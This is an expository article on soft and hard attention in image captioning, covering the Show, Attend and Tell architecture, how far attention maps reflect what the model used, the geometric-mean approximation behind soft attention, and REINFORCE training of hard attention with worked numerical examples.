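# Hard and Soft Attention in Image Captioning, and How Far Attention Maps Show What the Model Looked At

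## How a captioner with attention writes a sentence

Image captioning is the task of producing a sentence that describes a picture. Early systems filled in a template with the names of detected objects, or retrieved a caption written for another picture. *Attention-Based Transformer Models for Image Captioning Across Languages* (Albadarneh, Hammo and Al-Kadi, 2025) contrasts these systems with the neural captioners that have largely replaced them and that compose their own sentences.

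A neural captioner usually has an encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into words. In Show and Tell, an influential captioner from 2014, the encoder compressed the whole picture into one vector (a list of numbers) and passed it to the decoder once, at the start. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes, a decoder of this kind receives no spatial structure, so it can't show which part of the picture a word came from.

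With attention, the encoder gives the decoder a separate vector for each part of the image, and the decoder assigns each part a weight before writing each word. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) introduced the captioner that most later work on the subject starts from. The paper also showed the weights drawn over the image, with one map per word, and these attention maps soon became a common way of explaining a caption.

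### The picture becomes a grid

One photograph in the paper's appendix shows a woman throwing a frisbee. The model first resizes the photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops a 224 by 224 pixel square from the centre. For a 640 by 480 pixel photograph, the crop keeps about 57 percent of the area, and no attention map can show anything outside it.

The square then goes through a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which small filters slide over the image and respond to patterns. Xu and colleagues used VGG, a 19-layer network from Oxford already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Earlier captioners had taken their single vector from the top of such a network, where the layout of the image is lost. Xu and colleagues instead took features from a lower layer that keeps the layout. Four pooling steps each halve the width and height, shrinking 224 to 14, so the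 result is a 14 by 14 grid with 512 numbers at each location.

Those 196 lists of numbers are the annotation vectors, written $\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_{196}$. Each one corresponds only roughly to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, because the filters also take input from a wide area around the patch and neighbouring vectors share much of their input.

### From state to weights to word

The decoder is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which works through a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running record of it. The record has two parts, a memory $\mathbf{c}_t$ and a hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$, where $t$ counts the words. At each step the LSTM takes in the previous word, its own previous hidden state and a context vector $\hat{\mathbf{z}}_t$, the visual input that attention supplies for this word. From these it computes new candidate content $\mathbf{g}_t$ and three gates with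 values between 0 and 1, and updates the record:

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{g}_t + \mathbf{f}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_{t-1}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{c}_t) \odot \mathbf{o}_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. The forget gate $\mathbf{f}_t$ controls how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $\mathbf{i}_t$ controls how much new content is added, and the output gate $\mathbf{o}_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. The hidden state therefore carries a compressed history of the words so far and the visual input that came with them.

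Xu and colleagues computed the decoder's starting memory and hidden state from the unweighted average of all 196 annotation vectors. The decoder therefore has a rough summary of the entire crop before it writes the first word, and no attention map displays that summary.

For the frisbee photograph the model wrote "A woman is throwing a frisbee in a park." Consider the sixth word, "frisbee". A small feedforward network, $f_{\text{att}}$, compares each annotation vector with the previous hidden state and returns a score, and a softmax turns the 196 scores into attention weights:

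$$e_{ti} = f_{\text{att}}(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{h}_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{k=1}^{196} \exp(e_{tk})}$$

Every weight is positive, and the weights for one word sum to one. If one location scored 5 and the other 195 all scored 0, the first would get a weight of about 0.43 and each of the others about 0.003. This would look like a sharp peak on a map, even though the other locations together account for 0.57 of the total, more than half. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. They rank locations against each other, and they sum to one for both "a" and "frisbee", whether or not the picture helps predict the word.

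The weights for "frisbee" depend on $\mathbf{h}_5$, which the LSTM computed before it wrote the fifth word, "a". So the weights reflect "A woman is throwing" but not "a", which enters only at the next update, or "frisbee", which the model has not written yet. An attention map therefore shows weights that the model assigned before it chose the word printed under the map.

With the weights in hand, the model forms the context vector, updates the LSTM and gives every word in its vocabulary of 10,000 a probability:

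$$p(\mathbf{y}_t \mid \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_{t-1}) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{L}_o(\mathbf{L}_z\hat{\mathbf{z}}_t + \mathbf{L}_h\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{E}\mathbf{y}_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{E}\mathbf{y}_{t-1}$ is the vector for the previous word, and the matrices $\mathbf{L}$ are learned. The three terms in the sum come from the context vector, the state and the previous word. Then the cycle starts again with "in".

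In this formula, the context vector for "frisbee" affects the word both directly and through $\mathbf{h}_6$. But $\mathbf{h}_6$ also depends on earlier context vectors, the average of the whole image from the start, and the words already written. A map for "frisbee" shows only the weights behind the current context vector, so it explains the choice of word only in part.

### Soft and hard attention

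Soft and hard attention differ in how they turn the 196 weights and 196 annotation vectors into one context vector. Soft attention passes the decoder the weighted average of all the annotation vectors. Hard attention passes it the annotation vector of a single location, sampled with the weights as probabilities. The rest of the architecture can stay the same, though the sentences may differ. For the frisbee photograph, the hard version produced "A man and a woman playing frisbee in a field."

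Soft attention comes from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that neural translation models did badly on long sentences because the encoder had to compress each sentence into a fixed-length vector. They instead kept one annotation per source word and had the decoder compute a new weighted average of the annotations for each word of the translation. Their English-to-French model, trained on sentences of up to 50 words, showed no loss of quality on sentences of 50 words or more, where the fixed-vector model did far worse. They also explained why an average can be better than choosing a single source word. To translate "the" in "the man" into French, the model needs to see the next word to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and a weighted average can include both words.

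Sampling came from object recognition. Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, wanted to avoid processing every pixel of a large image. Their network takes a series of glimpses, small crops at sampled positions, and combines them before it classifies the image. On handwritten digits, its error was 42.85 percent with a single random glimpse of 8 by 8 pixels and 1.29 percent with six glimpses at learned positions. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, treat this model as the start of attention in deep vision networks. Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014), in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*, extended it to several objects per image and trained it to transcribe house numbers from street photographs, without being given the digits' positions. Because a sampled choice has no ordinary gradient, both groups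 trained the choice of position by reinforcement learning, as did Xu and colleagues for hard attention.

In glimpse models, a glimpse is a crop of raw pixels, and the network of Mnih and colleagues receives nothing from outside its glimpses. A captioner with hard attention samples a vector from a grid that a convolutional network has already computed from the full cropped image. The vector therefore contains some information about the surrounding area, and sampling it doesn't reduce the encoder's computation.

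Ba and colleagues met a related problem. They gave their model a coarse view of the whole image to help it choose the first glimpse, but saw that the classifier could learn from the coarse view instead of the glimpses. They therefore fed the coarse view into a separate recurrent layer, where it could influence the positions of the glimpses but could not reach the classifier directly. The captioner lacks this separation, since its average of the whole image goes straight into the state that produces the words.

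### Datasets and caption scores

Flickr30k is one of two photograph collections that recur in work on these models. It has 31,783 photographs from the website Flickr, each with five crowdsourced captions, according to *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* (2019). *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015) later added 276,000 hand-drawn boxes linked to phrases in the captions, which makes the collection useful for checking where an attention map's weight falls.

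COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, is larger. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, collected just over a million captions for it, with 82,783 images in the training set. They asked for captions of at least eight words that described all the important parts of the scene and left out unimportant details. The images come from searches for pairs of object categories and for types of scene, which were meant to find objects in their natural surroundings. This probably affects attention maps, because the surroundings in such pictures are often enough to guess the object.

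Three automatic scores compare a model's caption with the human ones:

- BLEU measures how many of the caption's words and short word sequences also occur in the human captions, with a penalty for captions that are too short.
- METEOR matches words one to one, accepts synonyms, shared stems and paraphrases, and balances the share of the caption that finds a match against the share of the human caption that does.
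- CIDEr measures similarity to the human captions as a group and gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in the dataset.

On COCO in 2015, Xu and colleagues reported a BLEU-4 score (based on matches of up to four words, here without the penalty for short captions) of 24.3 for soft attention and 25.0 for hard. On METEOR, soft attention scored higher, with 23.90 against 23.04. Show and Tell, which used a single vector, scored 24.6 on BLEU-4 in the same comparison, but that figure came from several models combined and a different split of the data. Attention therefore had no clear advantage over a single vector on BLEU-4, and the maps were a good part of its appeal.

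These scores alone are weak evidence of caption quality. Chen and colleagues scored an extra human caption against five others for the same image, and it reached only 0.217 on BLEU-4, or 21.7 on the scale above. The test images and exact formula differ from those of Xu and colleagues, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, people describe the same scene in many ways, and a model can match or beat a person on BLEU by sticking to common phrases.

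### What writes captions now

LSTM captioners no longer produce the best captions. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compares nine models from 2017 to 2025. The oldest pairs a convolutional network with an LSTM, and three use Transformers (networks that rely on attention throughout). The other five are multimodal large language models (general language models that also accept images), including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. One test image shows a nurse vaccinating a boy who laughs and yelps. The 2017 model described a young boy in a baseball hat and a man, while a multimodal model from 2024 mentioned the injection and the boy's reaction. On 100 such film scenes, the four older models scored well below the weakest human descriptions, and the multimodal models came close to the best human descriptions.

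Newer models are harder to interpret. The makers of those five have published little about their internal design, so Murlidaran and Eckstein sorted the models' errors by asking them targeted questions, such as what object a person in the scene was holding. To find out which regions a description depended on, they covered about a third of each image at a time and looked at how the description changed. They did this with all nine models and with people. Even when the design is public, a Transformer decoder has many sets of attention weights for each word. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained one with 32 sets and had to choose among them before they could compare a map with human gaze. They also trained a soft-attention LSTM on a 14 by 14 grid, much like the model of 2015, and did not have to choose there because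 it has only one set of weights for each word.

### Two things a map can get right

Even with a single set of weights, an attention map can be good in two ways. Its plausibility is how closely it matches where a person would look or point for a word, and its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used to produce that word.

An attention map can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the map for "frisbee" puts nearly all its weight on the frisbee, and the model gives the word a probability of 0.60. If someone paints grass over the frisbee and reruns the model with the same preceding words, "A woman is throwing a", the probability falls only to 0.57. The map is plausible because anyone would have pointed to the same spot, but it isn't faithful, since the model got the word almost entirely from the raised arm, the park and the phrase "throwing a".

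Xu and colleagues wrote that the alignments their model learned match human intuition very strongly. They supported this claim about plausibility with examples for the reader to inspect. They also presented the maps of mistaken captions as a way to gain intuition into "what the model saw", but that is a claim about faithfulness, which inspecting examples cannot establish. If the model did take "frisbee" from the woman's arm, for example, a faithful map would have its weight on the arm, and a person checking the map would probably mark it as an error.

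## Choosing between an average and a sample

Once a captioner has its 196 attention weights for a word, it can turn them into a context vector in either of two ways:

$$\text{soft:}\quad \hat{\mathbf{z}}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{ti}\,\mathbf{a}_i \qquad\qquad \text{hard:}\quad \hat{\mathbf{z}}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{196} s_{ti}\,\mathbf{a}_i, \quad P(s_{ti}=1) = \alpha_{ti}$$

In the hard formula, $s_{ti}$ is 1 for the sampled location and 0 for the other 195, so the sum equals the sampled location's annotation vector.

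In an invented example, an image has three locations with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and annotation vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0). Soft attention always passes the weighted average, (6, 3), to the decoder. Hard attention passes on (10, 0) with probability 0.6, (0, 10) with probability 0.3 and (0, 0) with probability 0.1. Over many draws these also average to (6, 3), but no single draw gives the decoder that vector, because no location in the image has it.

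The weight of 0.6 therefore means different things in the two models. Xu and colleagues interpret it in the soft model as the relative importance of a location in the blend, and in the hard model as the probability that the location is the right place to focus for the next word. The weights look like probabilities in both models because they sum to one, but *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that their central role in ordinary attention is only to define a weighted average. A soft weight of 0.6 on a frisbee is a mixing proportion, not a 60 percent chance that the model used only the frisbee. It also doesn't determine how much the frisbee contributes to the blend, because annotation vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.1 on a vector ten times as long adds more than a weight of 0.9 on the shorter one.

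"Hard attention" has a second meaning in theoretical work on Transformers, such as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). There it usually means attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, or splits the weight equally among positions that tie. Results about that mechanism don't automatically apply to a captioner that samples a position.

### The argument that soft attention approximates an average over predictions

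If the location is random, the probability of a word is an average over what the model would predict from each location:

$$p(y_t = k) = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{ti}\; p(y_t = k \mid \text{location } i)$$

Computing this averaged prediction directly takes one prediction per location. Xu and colleagues argued that soft attention approximates it with a single prediction made from the averaged vector. Their argument has two exact steps and two approximate ones.

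*Show, Attend and Tell* starts from the expected context vector, which is the average of the vectors that hard attention might draw, weighted by their probabilities. This average is $\sum_i \alpha_{ti}\mathbf{a}_i$, exactly what soft attention passes on.

The context vector then goes through the LSTM, which is not linear. If it were, the average of its outputs would equal its output at the average input. But a smooth curve is close to its tangent line over a short enough range, so Xu and colleagues used a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces the LSTM's curved functions with their tangents. They concluded that the expected hidden state is roughly the hidden state computed from the expected context vector. This approximation is less accurate the more the candidate annotation vectors differ in their effects on the LSTM.

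The next step concerns the softmax that turns word scores into probabilities. Let $n_{ki}$ be the score of word $k$ when the context vector comes from location $i$, and $p_{ki}$ the resulting probability. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, where an ordinary mean would add them up. Geometric means of probabilities do not sum to one over the vocabulary, so one divides by their total to get the normalized weighted geometric mean, or NWGM:

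$$\text{NWGM}_k = \frac{\prod_i p_{ki}^{\,\alpha_{ti}}}{\sum_j \prod_i p_{ji}^{\,\alpha_{ti}}} = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, n_{ki}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\sum_i \alpha_{ti}\, n_{ji}\right)}$$

The two expressions are equal because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the softmax denominator at each location is the same for every word, so it cancels. Averaging the scores and then applying one softmax therefore gives exactly the NWGM of the separate predictions. Soft attention does this only approximately, because the LSTM step introduces an error.

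That leaves the claim that the NWGM is close to the ordinary average. For this Xu and colleagues relied on *The Dropout Learning Algorithm* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2014). Dropout is a training method that switches off randomly chosen units, so that one network stands for a huge number of thinned-out networks. Ideally one would average the predictions of all of them, but an ordinary pass through the full network, with its connections scaled down, gives something close to their NWGM. Baldi and Sadowski, in *Understanding Dropout*, estimated the error for a unit with two possible outcomes. If its output has mean $E$ and variance $V$ across the thinned networks, then

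$$E - \text{NWGM} \approx \frac{V(1-2E)}{1-2V}$$

The geometric mean of the thinned networks' predictions equals the ordinary mean only if all the networks agree, and the gap tends to grow as they disagree more. *An empirical analysis of dropout* (2013) tested the geometric mean in practice and found it a suitable replacement for the ordinary mean.

That evidence comes from dropout networks, and only part of it applies to attention. According to Baldi and Sadowski, dropout training itself favours units whose output varies little from one thinned network to another. Attention has no such built-in tendency. If two locations in a photograph show different objects, they would probably support different words.

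### A word that neither location would choose

An invented example shows how much the two averages can differ. Attention gives 0.5 to a location on a dog and 0.5 to a location on a frisbee. The vocabulary is "dog", "frisbee" and "toy". The example leaves out the error from the LSTM step by assuming that the decoder's state is the same whichever location supplies the context vector. The scores for the three words, in that order, are (4, 0, 3) at the first location and (0, 4, 3) at the second.

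| Prediction made from | "dog" | "frisbee" | "toy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First location alone | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Second location alone | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two predictions | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Soft attention, with averaged scores (2, 2, 3) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

If the system writes the most probable word, with hard attention it writes "dog" or "frisbee", depending on which location it samples. With soft attention it writes "toy", the second most probable word at both locations.

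The result follows from the geometric mean, which is low for a word with strong support at one location and almost none at the other. The geometric mean of 0.72 and 0.01, for example, is only about 0.1. "Toy" has moderate support at both locations, so its geometric mean stays at 0.27. This becomes 0.58 when the model rescales the three numbers to sum to one.

The probability of "toy" is the same at both locations, so its variance is zero and the formula for two outcomes would predict no error, but the actual error is 0.31. With more than two words, the approximation can be wrong even for a word that has the same probability at both locations. Here, the differences between the locations for "dog" and "frisbee" change the total the model divides by, which changes the probability of "toy".

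### How large the gap can get

Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, proved a limit on the difference between the averaged prediction $p$ and the soft prediction $p_{\text{soft}}$. Treat the probability of a word as a function of the weights that go into the blend, where a hard sample is the special case with weight 1 on one location and 0 elsewhere. Let $c$ be an upper limit on the curvature of this function (formally, on the spectral norm of its matrix of second derivatives). Their Proposition 1 states that for every word

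$$|p(y_t) - p_{\text{soft}}(y_t)| \le c$$

The proof expands the function around the average weights. The constant term is the soft prediction. The linear term averages to zero because the samples' deviations from their mean average to zero. The remainder is at most $c/2$ times the expected squared distance between a sample and the average, and Deng and colleagues bounded that squared distance by 2.

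For a single sampled location one can compute the expected squared distance exactly. It equals $1 - \sum_i \alpha_{ti}^2$, which tightens the limit to

$$|p(y_t) - p_{\text{soft}}(y_t)| \le \frac{c}{2}\left(1 - \sum_{i} \alpha_{ti}^2\right)$$

If all the weight is on one location, the bracket is zero, and averaging the vectors, averaging the predictions and sampling all give the same result. A softmax can only approach this case, because it gives every location some positive weight. The larger the gap between the highest score and the rest, the closer it gets, as *The Transformer Cookbook* explains. On a 14 by 14 grid, a location that scores 10 above all the others gets a weight of 0.99. With a lead of 5, as in the earlier example, the peak has a weight of 0.43 and the bracket is still 0.81, compared with 0.995 for perfectly even weights. A map with one apparent peak can therefore be nearly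 as far from the case where all three methods agree as a map with no peak.

The bound does not show that the gap is small in a real captioner. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the first version is informative only when $c$ is below 1. In the toy example, the curvature midway between the two locations is already about 1.95. Deng and colleagues warned that the gap may be large for some prediction functions, but found that the soft approximation works remarkably well in practice.

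Their 2018 experiments, which trained the same architecture with soft attention and with the exact averaged prediction, give some idea of how much accuracy soft attention loses. On German-to-English translation, averaging the predictions scored 33.29 BLEU and soft attention 32.77. On visual question answering, in which the model weighs up to 36 regions of a picture before it answers a question about it, averaging the predictions scored 60.33 for accuracy and soft attention 58.93. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, got mixed results on the task of naming the one relevant picture in a mosaic of small photographs. In mosaics of five, averaging the predictions was more accurate than soft attention on a dataset with few classes (77.9 percent against 75.3) and less accurate on one with many (79.7 against 83.2).

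These results suggest that soft attention is better understood as a separate model than as a poor approximation of the averaged prediction. Its decoder trains on blends and can learn to use them. Vashisht and Ramaswamy showed this by fixing the weight on the relevant picture and training only the classifier. With soft attention, the training loss went to zero even at moderately large weights, since the relevant picture was always part of the blend. With hard attention or averaged predictions, the loss levelled off above zero for any weight below 1, because part of the training signal came from pictures unrelated to the label.

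Once a soft model predicts well, training therefore does little to sharpen its attention weights. On the five-picture mosaics with few classes, the soft models were right 75.3 percent of the time, but only 37.1 percent of cases met the 0.8 threshold for both the probability of the right label and the weight on the right picture. So when a soft-attention captioner predicts a word with high probability but produces a diffuse attention map, the map doesn't indicate a malfunction.

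### A map with two bright spots

Suppose a soft-attention map has one bright spot on a dog and another on a frisbee, and the model generates the word "toy". The frisbee alone might have been enough to produce the word, or the dog alone (perhaps it has a toy in its mouth), or only the blend of the two might have produced it. The attention weights would be the same in all three cases. Because "toy" is a reasonable word for the picture, a person checking the map would have no reason to suspect that neither spot alone would have made it the model's first choice.

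If the same map came from a hard-attention model, it would show the probability of sampling each location. The model would have used only one of the two locations. Readers would need its log of sampled locations to identify which one, because the map shows only the weights.

The problem is serious only if the spots support different words. Two spots on the two wheels of a bicycle probably support the same words, as do neighbouring locations, so it makes little difference whether the model averages vectors or predictions. Sometimes a word requires the blend, as in Bahdanau and colleagues' example of "the man". In a caption, "riding" may depend on both a person and a horse. A hard-attention model attends to only one of them at that step and has to get the other from its hidden state, or from whatever the sampled vector contains about the surrounding area.

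Someone with access to the model can distinguish these cases with little computation. They can keep the preceding words and the previous state fixed, replace the context vector first with one spot's annotation vector and then with the other's, and compare the two predictions with the original. If "toy" is the top prediction only with the blended vector, the map should not count as evidence that the model recognised a toy at either spot.

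### A penalty and a gate that alter the soft maps

Xu and colleagues made two additions to their soft model that affect what its maps look like. The first is a coverage penalty in the training objective:

$$L_d = -\log P(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{196}\left(1 - \sum_{t=1}^{C} \alpha_{ti}\right)^2$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the image, $C$ is the number of words in the caption and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner sum is the total weight that location $i$ receives over the whole caption, and the penalty pushes this total towards one. Xu and colleagues described this as encouraging the model to attend equally to every part of the image while it generates the caption.

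Captions of ordinary length cannot bring every location's total to the target of one. Each word distributes a total weight of one, so a nine-word caption has nine units to share among 196 locations, or about 0.05 each. When the square is expanded, the penalty equals $196 - 2C$ plus the sum of the squared totals, where $C$ is the number of words, so for a given caption length it only penalizes uneven totals. For nine words it is 178.4 if every location gets the same total, 187 if each word puts all its weight on a different location, and 259 if all nine words use the same one. A model can therefore concentrate each word's weight with only a small increase in the penalty if it moves between locations, but repeatedly returning to one location increases the penalty much more.

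In a caption about a single small object, several words may depend on the same few locations, but the penalty discourages the model from returning to them. Some of the weight a map shows on grass or sky may be there because the training objective rewarded spreading attention, not because the grass or sky helped with the word. Xu and colleagues observed that the penalty was important for the overall BLEU score and led to richer descriptions.

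The second addition is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the previous hidden state and multiplies into the context vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}_t = \beta_t \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{ti}\,\mathbf{a}_i, \qquad \beta_t = \sigma\big(f_\beta(\mathbf{h}_{t-1})\big)$$

The gate uses the function $\sigma$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate lets the decoder reduce its visual input for a word that depends little on the image. The weights alone cannot do this because they always sum to one. Xu and colleagues noticed that the weights put more emphasis on objects when the model included the gate.

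A map of the weights $\alpha_{ti}$ does not show the gate $\beta_t$. Suppose the scores in the "toy" example came entirely from the context vector. A gate of 0.1 would shrink them from (2, 2, 3) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.3), and the probabilities would be nearly even at 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36. The two bright spots would look the same, although the image would contribute almost nothing to the choice. Printing the gate's value beside each map is therefore worthwhile.

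Xu and colleagues made both additions only to the soft model, so differences between their soft and hard maps for the same photograph may not be due only to averaging and sampling.

### What each form costs

Hard attention saves very little computation in a captioner of this kind, although *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (2019) lists less computation as one of its advantages. Hard attention still has to score all 196 locations. It avoids only the weighted sum, which takes about 100,000 multiplications per word (196 locations times 512 numbers). The decoder's last layer, which scores 10,000 words, takes 10,000 multiplications for each number in its input, so it needs more than the weighted sum does if its input has at least eleven numbers.

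The bigger difference is in training. The soft model is differentiable throughout, so ordinary backpropagation can train it. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on COCO in under three days on a single graphics card of the time. Hard attention has to estimate its gradient from samples, which makes the gradient noisier. When Vashisht and Ramaswamy gave both forms equal computing time on COCO in 2023, the soft model reached a BLEU-4 of 20.9 and the hard model 10.4.

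Soft attention is also repeatable in use, since the same image and preceding words always give the same weights and context vector. Hard attention can produce a different caption on each run, so explaining a caption afterwards requires storing the sampled locations with it. Taking the location with the highest weight at test time, as Vashisht and Ramaswamy did with their hard-attention classifiers, makes the output repeatable, but the weights are then no longer the probabilities of choosing each location.

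Averaging the predictions exactly takes the most computation. Each context vector affects the later hidden states, so a full average over a caption has to cover every possible sequence of locations. For a five-word caption, that is $196^5$, or about 289 billion sequences. In their translation model, Deng and colleagues avoided this by passing the weighted average on to the next step and averaging predictions only for the current word, which requires just one prediction per location. They also tried keeping only the five highest weights, rescaled to sum to one. The BLEU score stayed at 33.3, though the model gave the correct words somewhat less probability.

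The same shortcut worked on models that Deng and colleagues had trained with soft attention, with only a small loss in performance. They took this as a possible sign that soft attention approximates the averaged prediction. Models trained to average predictions, however, performed poorly when given blended vectors at test time. Someone who starts with soft attention can therefore try averaging predictions over a few locations later without retraining the model.

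## Training hard attention

A captioner is trained on photographs paired with sentences, with no labels for which location belongs to which word. Soft attention can still learn its weights by backpropagation, because a small change in a weight slightly changes the context vector. With hard attention, a small change in a weight alters only the chance of drawing a location, not the annotation vector that a given draw supplies, so backpropagation through the decoder yields no gradient for the weights. Training therefore needs an objective that covers all the possible draws, and a way to estimate its gradient from a few of them.

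### A lower bound on the log-likelihood

Let $s$ stand for a sequence of sampled locations, one for each word of the caption, and $\pi(s)$ for the probability that the model draws it. The natural objective is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human caption $\mathbf{y}$. It averages over all possible sequences and then takes the logarithm:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{a}) = \log \sum_s \pi(s)\, p(\mathbf{y} \mid s, \mathbf{a})$$

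There are far too many sequences to add up. Drawing one sequence and taking the logarithm of the caption's probability is cheap, but it estimates a different quantity, in which the logarithm comes before the average:

$$L_s = \sum_s \pi(s)\, r(s), \qquad r(s) = \log p(\mathbf{y} \mid s, \mathbf{a})$$

Xu and colleagues trained hard attention to maximize $L_s$. The curve of the logarithm bends downwards, so a straight line between two points on the curve runs below it. For the same reason, an average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives

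$$L_s \le \log p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{a})$$

The two sides are equal only if the caption has the same probability under every sequence that the model could draw.

In an invented example with one word and two locations, the attention weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the decoder gives the correct word a probability of 0.1 from the first location and 0.5 from the second. The word's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, so the true log-likelihood is log 0.22 = −1.51. The bound is 0.7 log 0.1 + 0.3 log 0.5 = −1.82, which corresponds to a probability of only 0.16.

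Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* that the bound also exaggerates small differences between bad draws. If one draw gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.02, both have probably missed the relevant part of the image. Yet the logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.69, as much as the logarithms of 0.5 and 1 do. Most draws are bad early in training, so much of the training signal consists of such differences.

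### The REINFORCE gradient

To differentiate $L_s$ with respect to the model's parameters $W$, one applies the product rule to each term of the sum. This leaves a factor $\nabla_W \pi(s)$, the gradient of the sequence's probability, which sampling cannot estimate directly because it is no longer a probability multiplied by something. The identity $\nabla_W \pi = \pi\,\nabla_W \log \pi$ puts the probability back:

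$$\nabla_W L_s = \sum_s \pi(s) \Big[ \nabla_W r(s) + r(s)\, \nabla_W \log \pi(s) \Big]$$

The expression is now an average over sequences, so drawing one or a few gives an estimate of it. The first term in the brackets trains the decoder as if the drawn locations had been given. The second term trains the attention weights. It takes the direction that would make the drawn sequence more likely and scales it by a reward, $r(s)$, the caption's log-probability under that sequence. This is the REINFORCE method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning.

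In the two-location example, consider the gradient on the second location's score $e_2$, the number that goes into the softmax. The derivative of the draw's log-probability with respect to $e_2$ is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if the model draws the second location and −0.3 if it draws the first. Multiplying by the reward gives the one-sample estimates in the third column:

| Location drawn | Chance | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline −1.8 |
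|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.49 | 0.77 |
| Average over draws | | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Variance | | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The average estimate, 0.338, correctly raises the score of the better location. But when the model draws that location, the estimate without a baseline is −0.49, so the update lowers its score. The reward is a log-probability, which is never positive, so each update makes the drawn location less likely. The updates favor the better location only on average, because the worse location gets a more negative reward.

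Subtracting a number $b$, called a baseline, from the reward corrects most of this. The reward then measures whether a draw did better or worse than expected. With $b = -1.8$, both draws raise the second location's score, and the variance drops from 0.29 to 0.08. Without the baseline, one would have to average between three and four draws to get an equally steady estimate.

Subtracting $b$ leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities of all sequences sum to one:

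$$\sum_s \pi(s)\, b\, \nabla_W \log \pi(s) = b\, \nabla_W \sum_s \pi(s) = b\, \nabla_W 1 = 0$$

This holds for any $b$ that does not depend on the current draw. The baseline removes noise but does not correct the objective. In the example, the gradient of the true log-likelihood with respect to the same score is 0.382, so even a noiseless estimate of 0.338 would be somewhat too small.

### How Xu and colleagues reduced the noise

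Xu and colleagues used a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. After the $k$-th mini-batch (a small group of training captions that the model processes together), it is

$$b_k = 0.9\, b_{k-1} + 0.1\, r(\tilde{s}_k)$$

where $\tilde{s}_k$ is the sampled sequence. About a third of the old value remains after ten mini-batches, so the baseline follows the model as it improves. It is cheap, but it is one number for every picture and every caption. Xu and colleagues also drew each mini-batch from captions of a single length, to save computation, and a longer caption normally has a lower log-probability. Suppose captions cost about −2 per word and the baseline stands at −24. Every draw for an 8-word caption then appears 8 better than expected and every draw for a 16-word caption 8 worse, whichever locations the model chose. Anyone reimplementing the method could divide the reward by the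 caption's length, or keep one baseline per length.

The reward adds further noise because it is the log-likelihood of the whole caption. The reward for the location drawn for "frisbee" therefore includes how well the model predicted "woman" several words earlier. A draw cannot affect earlier words, so leaving them out of its reward would reduce the gradient's variance without changing its average.

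The second remedy adds an entropy term to the objective to favour spread-out attention weights. The entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i \alpha_{ti} \log \alpha_{ti}$, is zero when one location has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log 196 or about 5.28, when all 196 locations have the same weight. Xu and colleagues presented the term as a way to reduce variance. It also keeps the model sampling different locations, which matters because REINFORCE learns only about the locations it samples.

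With these two additions, the update for $N$ sampled sequences $s_1, \dots, s_N$ is

$$\nabla_W L_s \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ \nabla_W r(s_n) + \lambda_r \big(r(s_n) - b\big)\, \nabla_W \log \pi(s_n) + \lambda_e \nabla_W H_n \Big]$$

Here $H_n$ is the entropy of the attention weights for the $n$-th sequence, and $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_e$ are settings that Xu and colleagues chose by cross-validation. On average, the update equals the gradient of the lower bound only if $\lambda_r = 1$ and $\lambda_e = 0$.

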